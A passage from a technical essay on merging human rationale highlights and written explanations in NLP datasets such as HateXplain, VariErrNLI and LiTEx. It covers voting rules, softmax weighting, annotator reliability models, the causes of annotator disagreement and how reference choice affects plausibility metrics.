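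A majority vote can produce a highlight that no annotator made. If one annotator marks "clumsy" and "awful", another marks "awful" and "overlong", and a third marks "clumsy" and "overlong", each word gets two votes. The reference is then an exhaustive highlight of all three words, even though each annotator thought two were enough. A model that picked the same two words as one of the annotators would be penalized for missing the third.

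Phrases cause similar trouble, because the vote treats each word separately. In Sullivan and colleagues' study, half of one group marked all of "worst movie I have seen", and the rest marked only part of it. If researchers drew three people from that group at random, there would be an even chance that at least two had marked the whole phrase, so the reference for that passage might be five words long or just one.

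Researchers who want the reference to be a reason someone actually gave can choose the highlight that agrees best with the others. In the six-word review, A's average IoU with the other two is 0.50, B's is 0.46 and C's is 0.29, so A's highlight becomes the reference. The result can be empty only if someone's highlight was. However, this method discards the other annotators' highlights, and the three highlights tie in both awkward cases above.

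### When only two people highlighted the text

Majority rules become ambiguous when the number of annotators is even. Eilertsen and colleagues describe their method as majority voting and include a word if at least 50% of the annotators who gave highlights marked it. With three annotators, a word needs two marks. With two, it needs only one, so the rule keeps every word that either annotator marked (the union). Requiring *more* than half would keep only the words that both marked (the intersection).

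The following table shows what would happen to the six-word review if B had not provided a highlight:

| Rule | A, B and C | A and C only |
|---|---|---|
| At least half | clumsy, awful | clumsy, awful, overlong |
| More than half | clumsy, awful | awful |

Both rules give the same result for the full panel, but when an annotator is missing, one rule makes the reference longer and the other makes it shorter.

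Many toxic posts in *HateXplain* have only two highlights. Reichel found that the third is empty for 5,605 toxic posts, which is about half of them if Reichel counted as toxic the 11,415 posts voted hateful or offensive. Under the "at least 50%" rule, a word marked by only one person is included in the reference if the post has two highlights, but not if it has three. A model trained on these references would therefore learn from inconsistent examples of how much to mark.

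The same ambiguity affects datasets in which every text has two annotators, such as HateBRXplain. Muscato and colleagues define their hard references by a threshold of 0.5. Text that only one of two annotators highlighted has a share of exactly 0.5, so whether the reference includes it depends on whether 0.5 passes.

A missing highlight can also be counted as a mask of zeros, as if a third person had read the post and found nothing to mark. A word then needs marks from both real annotators to reach a majority of three, and the intersection of all three masks is always empty. Missing highlights also distort agreement scores. When Reichel compared each annotator's highlights with the union, the first annotator had an average F1 of 0.84 and the third only 0.35, mainly because many of the third annotator's highlights were blank. Papers that merge highlights should therefore report how many annotators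 each text had, how blank highlights were handled, and whether a word marked by exactly half the annotators was kept.

### How HateXplain turns marks into weights

A model's attention weights on the words of a text add up to 1, so researchers who want to train them on human highlights need a reference that also adds up to 1. The *HateXplain* researchers average the masks and then apply a softmax function, which converts any list of numbers into positive weights with a sum of 1:

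w_i = exp(a_i / T) / Σ_j exp(a_j / T)

Here a_i is the share of annotators who marked word i, w_i is the word's weight in the reference, and the denominator sums over all the words in the post. The temperature T is a positive number that controls how strongly the weights concentrate on the most-marked words.

| Word | Average | Average divided by its sum | Softmax, T = 1 | Softmax, T = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
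| clumsy | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| dialogue | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| awful | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| and | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| far | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| overlong | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

A softmax gives every word a weight above zero, even if nobody marked it. At a temperature of 1, the unmarked words "and" and "far" get about 0.11 each, more than a third of the weight of "awful". The problem is worse in longer texts. Suppose a post has 23 words, about the average for *HateXplain*, and all its annotators mark the same five. At a temperature of 1, the 18 unmarked words together get 57% of the weight.

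Lowering the temperature to 0.2 corrects this, leaving the unmarked words in that post with only 2% of the weight. But it also exaggerates the differences between marked words. In the six-word review, "awful" has three marks and "clumsy" has two, yet "awful" gets more than five times the weight. As the temperature approaches zero, all the weight goes to the words with the most marks, which here gives the intersection. At very high temperatures, every word gets the same weight. The choice of temperature therefore affects the reference as much as the choice of hard rule does.

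Dividing the average by its sum would avoid both problems, since unmarked words would get zero weight and the other weights would stay proportional to the marks. It fails only when nobody has marked anything. For normal posts, which have no highlights, *HateXplain* gives every word the same weight.

The researchers knew that the weights of marked and unmarked words could be too close, so they tuned the temperature on a validation set. They report choosing their settings by how well the model classified posts. The paper calls the result "ground truth attention", but the exact values depend partly on what helped a classifier, so they do not measure how important each word was to the annotators.

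The reference also has few distinct values. With three annotators, a word can have zero to three marks, so a post can have at most four different weights, and every word in an unmarked passage gets the same weight. In *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026), Tchuente Mondjo observes that the attention of an earlier model, trained on these references, varies a lot between neighbouring words where it should be constant, and proposes a model to smooth it out. Neighbouring words often do belong together, but the flat stretches in the reference also reflect how the annotators marked the text and how few of them there were. A larger panel might well have distinguished between the words.

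Eilertsen and colleagues skip the softmax and train attention directly towards the hard mask. Attention weights sum to 1, so they can't match a mask with two 1s. The closest they can get is half the weight on each word, which treats "clumsy" and "awful" as equally important.

### Do the rules produce different classifiers?

Tsukamoto and Li trained BERT on *HateXplain* with five different references. They kept the posts, majority labels, and training and test split the same. The model learned to predict both the label and the merged highlight, with highlight errors weighted 100 times as heavily as label errors.

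The average, intersection, union and majority rules produced four of the references. Tsukamoto and Li proposed the fifth, which they call SampleOneAgg. It picks one of the three hard references at random for each post in each of the five passes through the training data. The idea comes from machine translation, where a sentence can have several good translations and training can use a different one each time.

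Mehra, Subramaniam and Kundu (2022) had already compared three of these rules in *Exploring Hate Speech Detection with HateXplain and BERT*. They expected the intersection to improve accuracy, because words that everyone marked should be more strongly tied to the label, and the union to do no better than the average. The table shows both sets of results, with the same weight of 100 on the highlights. Token F1 measures how well the words the model attends to match the words people marked.

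| Reference | Accuracy, Tsukamoto and Li | Token F1, Tsukamoto and Li | Accuracy, Mehra and colleagues | Token F1, Mehra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.697 | 0.448 | 0.689 | 0.567 |
| Intersection | 0.685 | 0.531 | 0.700 | 0.535 |
| Union | 0.676 | 0.579 | 0.680 | 0.556 |
| Majority | 0.684 | 0.562 | – | – |
| Random sampling | 0.690 | 0.569 | – | – |

Tsukamoto and Li conclude that the average works best for classification but poorly for explanations, that the union does the opposite, and that sampling balances the two well. They warn that the differences should be interpreted cautiously because they trained only one model per rule.

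The accuracy differences are small. On the test set of 1,924 posts, the average's lead is about 23 posts over the intersection and about 40 over the union. Retraining the same model with a different random seed can change its accuracy by a similar amount. Eilertsen and colleagues trained their own BERT classifier five times on *HateXplain* and report a standard deviation of 0.007. If Tsukamoto and Li's models vary as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.010. The average's lead of 0.012 over the intersection could then easily be due to chance. Its lead of 0.021 over the union is about two standard deviations, but this is the largest of the ten differences between pairs of rules, and the largest of ten is often that big by chance.

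The older study is reason for the same caution, because it ranked the methods differently. Mehra and colleagues found the intersection more accurate than the average by 0.011, almost exactly the reverse of Tsukamoto and Li's result. The union was the least accurate in both studies, which is the only pattern in accuracy they share.

The token F1 scores vary more, and seeds alone are unlikely to explain this, since Eilertsen and colleagues report a standard deviation of only 0.002 for that score. But results for the same rule also vary widely between papers. For BERT trained on averaged highlights, the original *HateXplain* paper reports 0.411, Tsukamoto and Li report 0.448, and Mehra and colleagues report 0.567. This range of 0.156 is wider than the gap between the best and worst rules in Tsukamoto and Li's experiment, so implementation details, perhaps including the softmax temperature, seem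 to matter more than the rule.

This also undermines one of the older study's conclusions. Mehra and colleagues report that changing the merging rule massively improved explanations, but they compare their intersection and union models with the original paper's score of 0.411. Their own model trained on the average scored 0.567, higher than both the intersection and union models.

With three annotators, Tsukamoto and Li's sampling method gives the model the same graded information over time as averaging does, which is another reason to doubt that averaging itself leads to poor explanations. The three hard masks for the six-word review are 001000, 101000 and 111001, and their average is 2/3, 1/3, 1, 0, 0, 1/3, which is also the average of A's, B's and C's highlights. The two averages match because a word with one mark passes one of the three rules, a word with two marks passes two, and a word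 with three marks passes all of them. Tsukamoto and Li suggest that graded values guide the model less clearly than hard masks, but the sampled references had a token F1 of 0.569 and the average had 0.448, so the graded values alone can't be the cause. The cause may be the rescaling that turns the average into attention weights.

Among the hard rules, token F1 rises with the number of words a rule keeps, from the intersection to the majority to the union. Mehra and colleagues partly support this result, as they also found a higher score for the union than for the intersection. But the scoring method may explain it. Reichel describes the union as the method *HateXplain* uses to prepare highlights for scoring. If the scoring program in these studies did the same, the union models learned from the same reference that was later used to score them.

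Tsukamoto and Li describe every post as having three highlights, although many have only two, and they do not explain how they filled in the missing ones. If they used blank masks, the intersection would have been empty for about half of the toxic posts, and the model trained on it would have had far less to learn from than the models it was compared with.

To settle these questions, a study would need to train models under each merging rule with the same code and several seeds, tune the temperature separately for the averaging rule, and score every model against the same separate set of highlights.

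### Weighting annotators by reliability

Counting marks gives every annotator the same influence. Many researchers would prefer to give careful annotators more weight, but they rarely know in advance who they are. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate both the correct answers and the annotators' error rates from the annotations alone. Its motivating case was doctors who record different answers from the same patient.

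The method, when applied to highlights, assumes that each word either belongs to the true rationale or does not. It also assumes that each annotator has one probability of marking a word that belongs and another of marking a word that doesn't.

1. Start with a rough reference, such as the majority vote.
2. Compare each annotator's marks with the reference across all the texts, and estimate that person's two probabilities.
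3. Use these probabilities to recalculate how likely each word is to belong to the rationale.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

The third step uses Bayes' rule. The odds that a word belongs are its prior odds multiplied by one factor per annotator:

factor = P(this annotator's decision | word belongs) / P(this annotator's decision | word does not belong)

Suppose 30% of words belong to a rationale, and annotators A, B and C each mark 60% of those words. A also marks 5% of the words that don't belong, B marks 30% and C marks 2%. A mark from B multiplies the odds that a word belongs by 0.60 / 0.30 = 2, and a mark from C multiplies them by 0.60 / 0.02 = 30.

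| Word | Marked by | In the majority? | Probability that it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| clumsy | A, B | Yes | 0.81 |
| dialogue | B | No | 0.13 |
| awful | A, B, C | Yes | more than 0.99 |
| and, far | nobody | No | 0.04 |
| overlong | C | No | 0.76 |

"Dialogue" and "overlong" each have one mark, so no rule based on counting can separate them. The model keeps "overlong" and rejects "dialogue" because C rarely marks a word without good reason and B often does. With a cut-off of 0.5, the reference is "clumsy", "awful" and "overlong", the exhaustive highlight that the counting rules did not produce. The method works here because the example's invented error rates are correct. In practice, error rates have to be estimated, and the estimates are poor when an annotator has worked on only a few texts.

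The basic model also treats every word as a separate decision. If someone highlights "worst movie I have seen" in one drag, the model counts five independent judgements instead of one. Later models take word order into account. *Aggregating and Predicting Sequence Labels from Crowd Annotations* (Nguyen and others, 2017) makes the probability that a word belongs to a span depend on whether the previous word does. *A Bayesian Approach for Sequence Tagging with Crowds* (Simpson and Gurevych, 2019) also makes an annotator's decision depend on that person's previous one, which helps to describe people who habitually mark long stretches. Both papers test their models on tasks such as finding names in news articles, where annotators can be plainly right or wrong.

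*MARTA* (2021), by Arous, Dolamic and colleagues, combines this kind of estimate with the training of the classifier. Workers label texts and select the passages that justify their labels. A single statistical model then learns how reliable each worker is and how much attention the classifier should give to different parts of a text. Arous and colleagues report that this improves both accuracy and explanations compared with earlier methods. A joint model can use information that voting leaves out, such as whether a worker's selected passages help to predict labels in other texts. This is useful for training, but the merged reasons are unsuitable for an independent test of the same classifier, because the classifier helped produce them.

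All these models assume that there is one correct answer and that annotators depart from it by mistake. The data can't confirm this assumption, because the model estimates reliability mainly from agreement with the answer it has inferred. If two thirds of a panel judge films by their dialogue and one third by their length, and all of them mark their reasons carefully, the model will probably treat the dialogue as the true reason and the smaller group as unreliable. It would then give that group even less influence than a simple average would. The screening methods that Fleisig and colleagues tested remove people with unusual opinions for much the same reason.

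Annotators who share the same view may still look unreliable because they followed the instructions. Someone who was asked for only enough evidence and stopped after one word would seem to miss most of the true rationale. The estimated error rate would then reflect how much the person marks rather than how well. Reliability models are therefore most useful when the task defines a complete and fairly objective answer, such as every sentence that reports a patient's test result. They are riskier for hate speech, where careful readers may disagree about what makes a post hateful.

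### Why written reasons need another approach

None of these rules works for free-text rationales, which have no shared list of words to vote on. Suppose three people explain a negative label with "The script is clumsy", "The dialogue sounds awkward" and "Awful writing, and far too long". All three criticized the writing, but a word-by-word majority would keep only "the", the one word that appears in at least two of the comments.

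The simplest solution is to keep every explanation. A training procedure can then pick a different one each time it returns to the text, as the translation methods behind SampleOneAgg do with alternative translations. For scoring, researchers can compare a model's explanation with each human one and keep the best match. This does not penalize a model for giving one of several good reasons, but it rewards matching a careless explanation as much as a thoughtful one.

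Researchers can also have annotators vote on whole explanations in a second round, like VariErrNLI's, and discard those that most annotators reject. If they need only one explanation per text, they can keep the one with the most support or the one most similar to the rest. Choosing by similarity favours generic comments, since "The film is bad" resembles almost every explanation of a negative label.

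A third option is to sort the explanations into types and count how many comments mention each type. All three comments above mention the writing, and one also mentions the length, so "writing" would have three votes and "length" one. The counts can serve as a soft reference, much like the average for highlights, but they depend on how narrow the types are. If "script" and "dialogue" were separate types, the three comments might have no majority.

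A person or a language model could also write a summary that combines the explanations. A summary can preserve all the points, but like the highlight of words 1, 2 and 3, it may include a reason that none of the annotators gave. The annotators would need to confirm that it represents their views.

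## Why annotators give different reasons

How researchers should merge annotators' highlights depends on why the highlights differ. Take the review "Clumsy dialogue, awful and far overlong". If annotator C marked "overlong" by accident, a majority vote correctly drops it. If C marked it because the length would put some viewers off, the vote discards a good reason. Muscato and colleagues suggest that rationales may differ because people have different styles, values and interpretations. There are also more ordinary causes, most of which the same review can illustrate.

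| Cause | Example | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Someone marks only "and" | The annotator fails easy test questions, or rejects the mark on seeing it again |
| Unclear instructions | One person marks enough evidence and another marks all of it | Clearer instructions reduce the difference |
| Span habits | One person marks "overlong" and another "awful and far overlong" | The same people mark long stretches in every text |
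| Several sufficient reasons | One person marks "clumsy" and another "overlong" | Each accepts the other's reason |
| Ambiguous text | A different review reads only "Quite a film" | Most people hesitate over this text or change their answers |
| Background or values | One person counts length as a fault and another doesn't | The same people differ in the same way on similar texts, and again later |

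A single round of annotation provides little of this evidence, because the reasons B and C record would differ in the same way whether one of them was tired or they look for different things in a film.

### What repeated annotations reveal

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt a method from psychology and survey research for separating real differences between people from measurement error. In their model, the label that annotator i gives text j on occasion t depends on five quantities:

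- μ_j, the reading of the text that people share
- δ_ij, the annotator's own lasting departure from that reading
- β_j, the difficulty or ambiguity of the text
- ρ_i, the annotator's general tendencies, such as strictness
- σ_ijt, passing influences such as tiredness or distraction

The same reasoning applies to highlights. Researchers need several annotators for each text to estimate β, many texts from each annotator to estimate ρ, and repeated annotations by the same person to separate δ from σ. Brandl and Eberle's study includes a few such repeated annotations.

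Without repeat annotations, the evidence is indirect. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* found that a hate-speech classifier benefited when its input included words that only some annotators had marked. This suggests that annotators didn't mark the disputed words merely by accident. But the extra text might have helped regardless of which words it contained. Adding the same number of unmarked words instead would help test this.

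The causes of disagreement also tend to occur together. *Learning to Explain* attributes its high agreement on film reviews to obvious words such as "excellent" and "terrible", and its lower agreement on grammar to the subtlety of the task. But the two tasks also differ in the length of the highlights, which averaged 15 words for grammar and 3 for film reviews.

### Six groups of annotators

Few datasets record enough about their annotators to study the effect of background. For *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) collected labels and highlights from 744 people recruited through Prolific. They split Black or African American, Latino or Hispanic, and White participants into people under 36 and people over 37, making six groups. One member of each group annotated each text, and each person annotated about ten texts.

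| Dataset | Texts | Annotators per group | Texts with the same label from all six groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaSent | 480 sentences from reviews of products and services | 48 | 209 (44%) |
| SST-2 | 263 sentences from film reviews | 26 | 152 (58%) |
| CoS-E | 500 common-sense questions | 50 | 161 (32%) |

Participants chose their own labels and then marked the words that supported them. Jakobsen and colleagues did not supply labels, because people are poor at explaining other people's choices and supplied labels might suit some groups better than others. For the sentiment datasets, DynaSent and SST-2, participants marked all the words they considered evidence. For the common-sense questions, they marked a word if removing it would make them less confident.

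People who choose different labels will mark different words, so Jakobsen and colleagues compared highlights only on texts with full label agreement. The groups still differed. White annotators' highlights were on average the most similar to those of other groups, while young Black annotators' highlights were the least similar, especially on the sentiment datasets. Leaving out the other texts removes between 42% and 68% of the data, probably including many texts on which the groups' views differ most, so the groups may look more alike than they are.

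Jakobsen and colleagues then compared each group's highlights with explanations from 16 language models trained on the same tasks. They used two methods to score each word's influence on a model's prediction. They then took as many of the highest-scoring words as the group had highlighted on average and calculated F1 against the group's highlights.

On the sentiment datasets, the models matched older annotators better than younger ones within each ethnic group, except that they matched younger White annotators better on film reviews. On the common-sense questions, there were no large differences between groups. With one of the two methods, the average F1 was 0.29 and the average gap between a model's best- and worst-matched groups was 0.054. Larger models predicted labels better but mostly matched human highlights less well, and their gaps between groups were no smaller. A model that predicted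 a group's labels well did not necessarily match that group's highlights.

The gaps are hard to attribute to age or ethnicity. Each text had only one annotator per group, so a difference between two groups on that text may come from the two individuals. Averaging over texts helps, but each group's average still depends on only 26 to 50 people. If one of 26 annotators marked every word instead of 30% of them, the group's average would rise by almost three percentage points. On film reviews, the average share of words marked ranged from 25.1% for young Black annotators to 32.7% for young White annotators. Some of the low F1 scores could therefore reflect how much people marked rather than what they considered important.

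The study also has no comparison within groups. To show that background matters, researchers would need to know whether, for example, two young White annotators agree with each other more than either agrees with an older Black annotator. The groups are more clear-cut than the population because Jakobsen and colleagues excluded people whose self-reported ethnicity differed from their Prolific profile. Many of these people were registered as Latino but identified as White. Age and ethnicity are also only rough indicators of someone's values. The study is good evidence that people who agree on a label mark different words, but weaker evidence that their backgrounds are the reason.

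### Mistakes that annotators recognize

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) created the VariErrNLI dataset to separate mistakes from human label variation, which they define as different labels given for valid reasons. The annotators were master's students in computational linguistics and one of the study's authors. They labeled 500 pairs of texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed, and explained each label they gave ("implies", "contradicts" or "neither"). At least a month later, they judged everyone's explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if none of the people who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation.

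In one pair, the first text says that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the second says that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators answered "neither" because the first text gives only the lowest price, and everyone accepted their explanations. A third answered "contradicts" because the first text says 5 or 6 cents, not $5. Two of the other three annotators accepted this explanation, but the annotator who wrote it later rejected it, so the label counts as an error. The fourth answered "implies" with the explanation "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper", which all four rejected. The fourth annotator's answer looks like a slip, but the third annotator seems to have changed their mind.

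| Explanations kept | Number | Different labels per pair | Agreement on labels (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,933 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Accepted by the writer | 1,712 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Accepted by at least two of the other three | 1,601 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

Agreement rises partly because dropping the explanations that most colleagues reject mainly removes minority labels, which raises alpha even if those labels were reasonable. The writers' own judgments are better evidence of mistakes because nobody had to reach agreement, but reading the other explanations may have changed some writers' minds. Even after the writers withdrew the explanations they no longer accepted, the pairs averaged 1.5 different labels.

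Weber-Genzel and colleagues report self-identified errors in 188 of the 500 pairs. Only 129 of the 878 distinct labels (15%) meet their definition of an error, so the 188 probably includes every pair with at least one withdrawn explanation.

Labels that few annotators chose were more likely to be errors, but most were not. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked labels from least to most often chosen, 42 of the first 100 were errors. Each of the other 58 still had the support of at least one annotator who had chosen it. A majority vote would discard both the errors and the defensible minority answers.

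The method can't detect a lasting misunderstanding, because someone who has misread the guidelines may approve the same faulty explanation a month later. It also takes a lot of time. Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, which comes to about 20 minutes per pair for all four annotators combined.

Researchers could do the same with highlights by showing annotators everyone's marks and asking whether each marked word supports the label. For the six-word review, B might withdraw "dialogue" and A might accept C's "overlong". Researchers can't tell from mark counts alone which words annotators would withdraw or accept.

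### Same label, different reason

Annotators who agree on a label may still have different reasons for it. *LiTEx* (2025) sorts written explanations of sentence pairs into eight kinds. Six rely on the sentences themselves, for example on a word's meaning or something the first sentence doesn't mention. The other two rely on everyday facts or on knowledge of customs and typical causes.

A trained annotator applied these categories to 1,002 pairs from e-SNLI, each with three explanations for the same label. In 613 pairs (61%), the explanations fell into more than one category. The share was 78% for pairs labeled "implies", 57% for "contradicts" and 48% for "neither". Some of this variation could come from explanations that contained two reasons, which the researchers split into separate items. Splitting added only 102 items, so at least 511 pairs (51%) would have more than one category without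 it.

Annotators can highlight the same words for different reasons. In one example from *LiTEx*, two people marked exactly the same words, "sweatshirt" and "tank top", to support the same label. One wrote that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other wrote that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. In other cases, people marked different words but wrote essentially the same explanation.

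Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the eight categories to data in which annotators also disagreed about labels, in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*. They used two datasets, VariErrNLI and LiveNLI. LiveNLI has 122 pairs, for which crowd workers gave labels and explanations together. In each dataset, they compared four people who had annotated many of the same pairs. The table shows the share of comparisons in which two annotators gave the same kind of reason.

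| Labels from the four annotators | VariErrNLI | LiveNLI |
|---|---|---|
| All four the same | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Three to one | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Two to two | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Two, one and one | 0.50 | 0.54 |

In LiveNLI, agreement on labels is a poor indicator of agreement on reasons. When all four annotators chose the same label, they gave different kinds of reasons in 38% of comparisons. When they split over all three labels, they still gave the same kind of reason in 54% of comparisons.

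People can also give the same reason for different labels. In one pair of texts from LiveNLI, the first says that an author began with hunches about what can go wrong in managing an agency, and the second says that these hunches weren't realistic. Two annotators pointed out that the first text doesn't say whether the hunches were realistic, but one chose "neither" and the other "contradicts". They had read the text the same way but understood the labels differently, which better instructions might fix.

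Other differences look like personal habits. One LiveNLI annotator relied on knowledge of customs and typical causes in 54% of explanations, while two others did so in 20% and 16%. All three annotated largely the same texts, so the texts can't explain much of this gap.

Hong and colleagues also found that annotators who gave the same kind of reason usually chose the same label, while those who chose the same label gave the same kind of reason less often. They conclude that reasoning is the main source of variation. But the categories of reasons are not independent of the labels. For example, saying that the first text does not mention something is close to the definition of "neither", so two people who give that reason will usually choose that label.

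### The same person with a text and a picture

*In the Eye of the Beholder* compares annotators' reasons with their own earlier ones. Annotators first judged 225 sentence pairs. Later, they judged the same pairs with the first sentence replaced by the photograph it described. Each item had five annotators, who gave a label and an explanation both times.

The researchers selected the 170 items for which the amount or pattern of disagreement had changed. This gave 850 pairs of explanations, each by one person, which they sorted by hand:

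| | Same reason | Different reason |
|---|---|---|
| Same label | 234 | 157 |
| Different label | 14 | 414 |

The remaining 31 pairs were too brief or vague to classify. Most people who changed their label also changed their reason, as did 40% of the 391 who kept their label. For example, one annotator twice answered that a sentence about a girl was false, first because she was playing and not learning a new program, and then because her parents were not in the photograph.

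These figures probably overstate how often people's reasons change, because they leave out 55 items on which the labels didn't change or everyone switched together. It is also unclear how much of the change was due to the photographs. Nobody judged the same sentence pair twice without one, so some people might have given a different reason the second time anyway.

The study also provides evidence against carelessness. Annotators on both sides of three-to-two splits were fairly sure of their answers, with an average confidence of about 4.7 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 5.4 on unanimous items. When asked whether a dog playing with a football was happy, two annotators said yes and three said it was impossible to tell, and each gave the same answer again after seeing the photograph. This looks like a lasting difference in how readily people attribute feelings to animals. Annotators also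 disagreed about whether two dogs in a photograph were pit bulls, and their answers depended on how well they knew the breed.

### What carries over to single texts

The percentages from these studies do not apply to reviews or social media posts. Annotators of sentence pairs judge how two texts, or a text and a picture, relate to each other, and they often need outside knowledge. The label "neither" usually depends on missing information. In a film review, the evidence is more often in the words.

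People can also agree on a label for different reasons when they judge single texts. Jakobsen and colleagues found sentences that annotators all labeled the same way but highlighted differently. Annotators could also highlight the same words for different reasons. Two people might both mark the name of a group in a hateful post, one because the post insults the group and the other because it calls for violence against them. Researchers would need to collect written reasons alongside the highlights to find out how often this happens.

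The split votes between "offensive" and "hateful" in *HateXplain* resemble the confusion over "neither" and "contradicts". Written reasons would help separate disagreement about the post from disagreement about the labels.

### Models that imitate or replace annotators

If people have their own ways of reasoning, a model might learn to reproduce them. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* attempts this with VariErrNLI's four annotators. A classifier predicts an annotator's labels from a sentence pair and the annotator's identity, age, gender, nationality and education. A language model then writes the explanation that annotator might have given. One version of the language model receives the classifier's predictions as text, and the other also receives the classifier's internal representation of the sentence pair and the annotator.

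| Version | F1 for labels | Similarity in meaning to the person's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier classifier without explanations | 70.5 | – |
| Predictions passed on as text | 92.3 | 51.0 |
| Internal representation passed on | 93.9 | 53.4 |

The paper credits explanations for the large gain on labels, but neither version uses them to train the classifier, so the source of the gain is unclear. The similarity scores are moderate and lack a baseline. Hong and colleagues found that when VariErrNLI's annotators agreed on a label, their explanations were about 53% similar on average. The two papers may have measured similarity differently, but on these figures the model's explanations are no closer to those of the person it imitates than another annotator's would be.

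A model can also predict an annotator's labels well without reproducing their reasons. With the second version, the model predicted one annotator's labels best (F1 95.5) but matched that same annotator's explanations worst (45.8). The test set has only 50 sentence pairs, and three of the four annotators were Chinese master's students in their twenties, so the results can't show whether the model learned anything from the personal details beyond who each person was.

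Other researchers have a model write explanations without making it imitate a particular annotator. *A Rose by Any Other Name* (2024) concludes that model-written explanations are good substitutes for human ones when estimating how people's labels are distributed. But an explanation can help predict how many people will choose "contradicts" even if none of them would give it as their reason.

*LiTEx* compared model-written explanations with human ones. When the researchers gave GPT-4o only a sentence pair and its label, its explanations had a similarity of 0.56 to the closest human explanation. Asking it to mark the important words first made no difference, but describing the eight kinds of reasons raised the score to 0.61. With Llama 3.3, marking words first lowered the score from 0.47 to 0.37. Each generated explanation was scored against its closest human match, so a model could score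 well by repeating the most common reason. The test therefore doesn't show that a model can reproduce the range of human reasons.

Models may be more useful for checking explanations than for replacing them. Weber-Genzel and colleagues asked GPT-4 how well each explanation in VariErrNLI supported its label. Of the 100 labels it rated most doubtful, 46 were errors. Using the other annotators' judgments instead found 47, and random selection about 15. Over the full list, the annotators' judgments were clearly better. Newer models may do better than GPT-4, but GPT-4 could already be used to choose which explanations to send back to their writers.

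Models are less helpful for predicting where people will disagree. *In the Eye of the Beholder* tested 13 fairly small models that process text and images. The correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's was typically 0.24 for sentence pairs and 0.15 for photographs.

### When "variation" becomes an excuse

Treating disagreement as information can hide poor annotation. A project with vague guidelines and hurried workers will produce a lot of disagreement, which its organizers could present as a variety of perspectives. Even in VariErrNLI, whose annotators were trained and had to explain every label, 15% of the distinct labels lost the support of everyone who had chosen them. Weber-Genzel and colleagues warn that variation often conceals errors.

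If disagreement is only noise, it should follow no pattern from one text to the next. Chew and colleagues tested this on VariErrNLI's second round by estimating what affected whether an annotator accepted an explanation. The typical chance of acceptance was about 90%.

| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Who judged the explanation | 1.16 |
| Which sentence pair it was about | 0.94 |
| The combination of writer and judge | 0.23 |
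| Who wrote the explanation | 0.02 |

A large variance for sentence pairs means some pairs were difficult for everyone. The variance for combinations of annotators shows whether certain people regularly accepted or rejected each other's reasons. Chew and colleagues conclude that a model in which each annotator has their own truth describes the data better than one with a single correct answer.

The figures only partly support this conclusion. By the paper's own criterion, individual truths should make the variances for writers and combinations much larger than the variance for sentence pairs, but both are much smaller. The variance is largest for judges, which may reflect how strict each judge is rather than different readings of the text. The combinations also include annotators judging their own explanations, which they may have accepted more readily than other people's. The disagreement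 has a pattern, but with only four annotators, the evidence for individual truths is weak.

Chew and colleagues add that a pattern would not prove that several answers are correct. Two annotators may agree regularly because they use the same poor shortcut, such as choosing "implies" whenever two sentences share many words. Experts may also agree on one answer and novices on another, with only one group being right.

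Calling a minority reason "variation" is therefore not enough to support it. The reason is more credible if the annotator still accepts it later, if others can see how it supports the label, and if the same person gives similar reasons for similar texts. Chew and colleagues recommend collecting repeated judgments, having the same people annotate the same texts, and recording information about the annotators. A project that can't run a full second round could repeat a sample of texts. It could also add the test questions that Fleisig and colleagues recommend, to catch annotators who make the same mistake both times.

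## How the choice of reference changes a model's score

Annotators mark different words for the same label, so a model's plausibility score depends on whose marks researchers use as the reference. It also depends on how they measure the match. Most studies use measures that DeYoung and colleagues adopted for ERASER, which all run from 0 to 1.

### One highlight, five references

Suppose a classifier labels the review "Clumsy dialogue, awful and far overlong" as negative. An explanation method scores each word's influence on the prediction, giving 0.40 to "awful", 0.25 to "clumsy", 0.20 to "overlong", 0.08 to "dialogue", 0.05 to "far" and 0.02 to "and". The three highest-scoring words become the model's highlight, with the mask 101001.

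Token F1 compares this highlight with a reference word by word. Annotator A marked "clumsy" and "awful". Two of the model's three words are in A's highlight, so precision is 2/3. Both of A's words are in the model's highlight, so recall is 1, and F1 is 0.80.

IoU F1 calculates precision and recall from matching spans (unbroken runs of marked words) instead of single words. Under ERASER's rule, two spans match if their IoU is greater than 0.5.

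The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) uses the influence scores directly. A program goes down the list of words from the highest score to the lowest and calculates precision and recall after each one. The area is large if the reference words are near the top of the list. A common way to calculate it is to average the precision at the position of each reference word. C marked "awful" and "overlong", which rank first and third, so the precisions are 1 and 2/3 and the AUPRC is 0.83.

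| Reference | Words in it | Token F1 | IoU F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | clumsy, awful | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| B | clumsy, dialogue, awful | 0.67 | 0 | 0.92 |
| C | awful, overlong | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Majority | clumsy, awful | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Union | clumsy, dialogue, awful, overlong | 0.86 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

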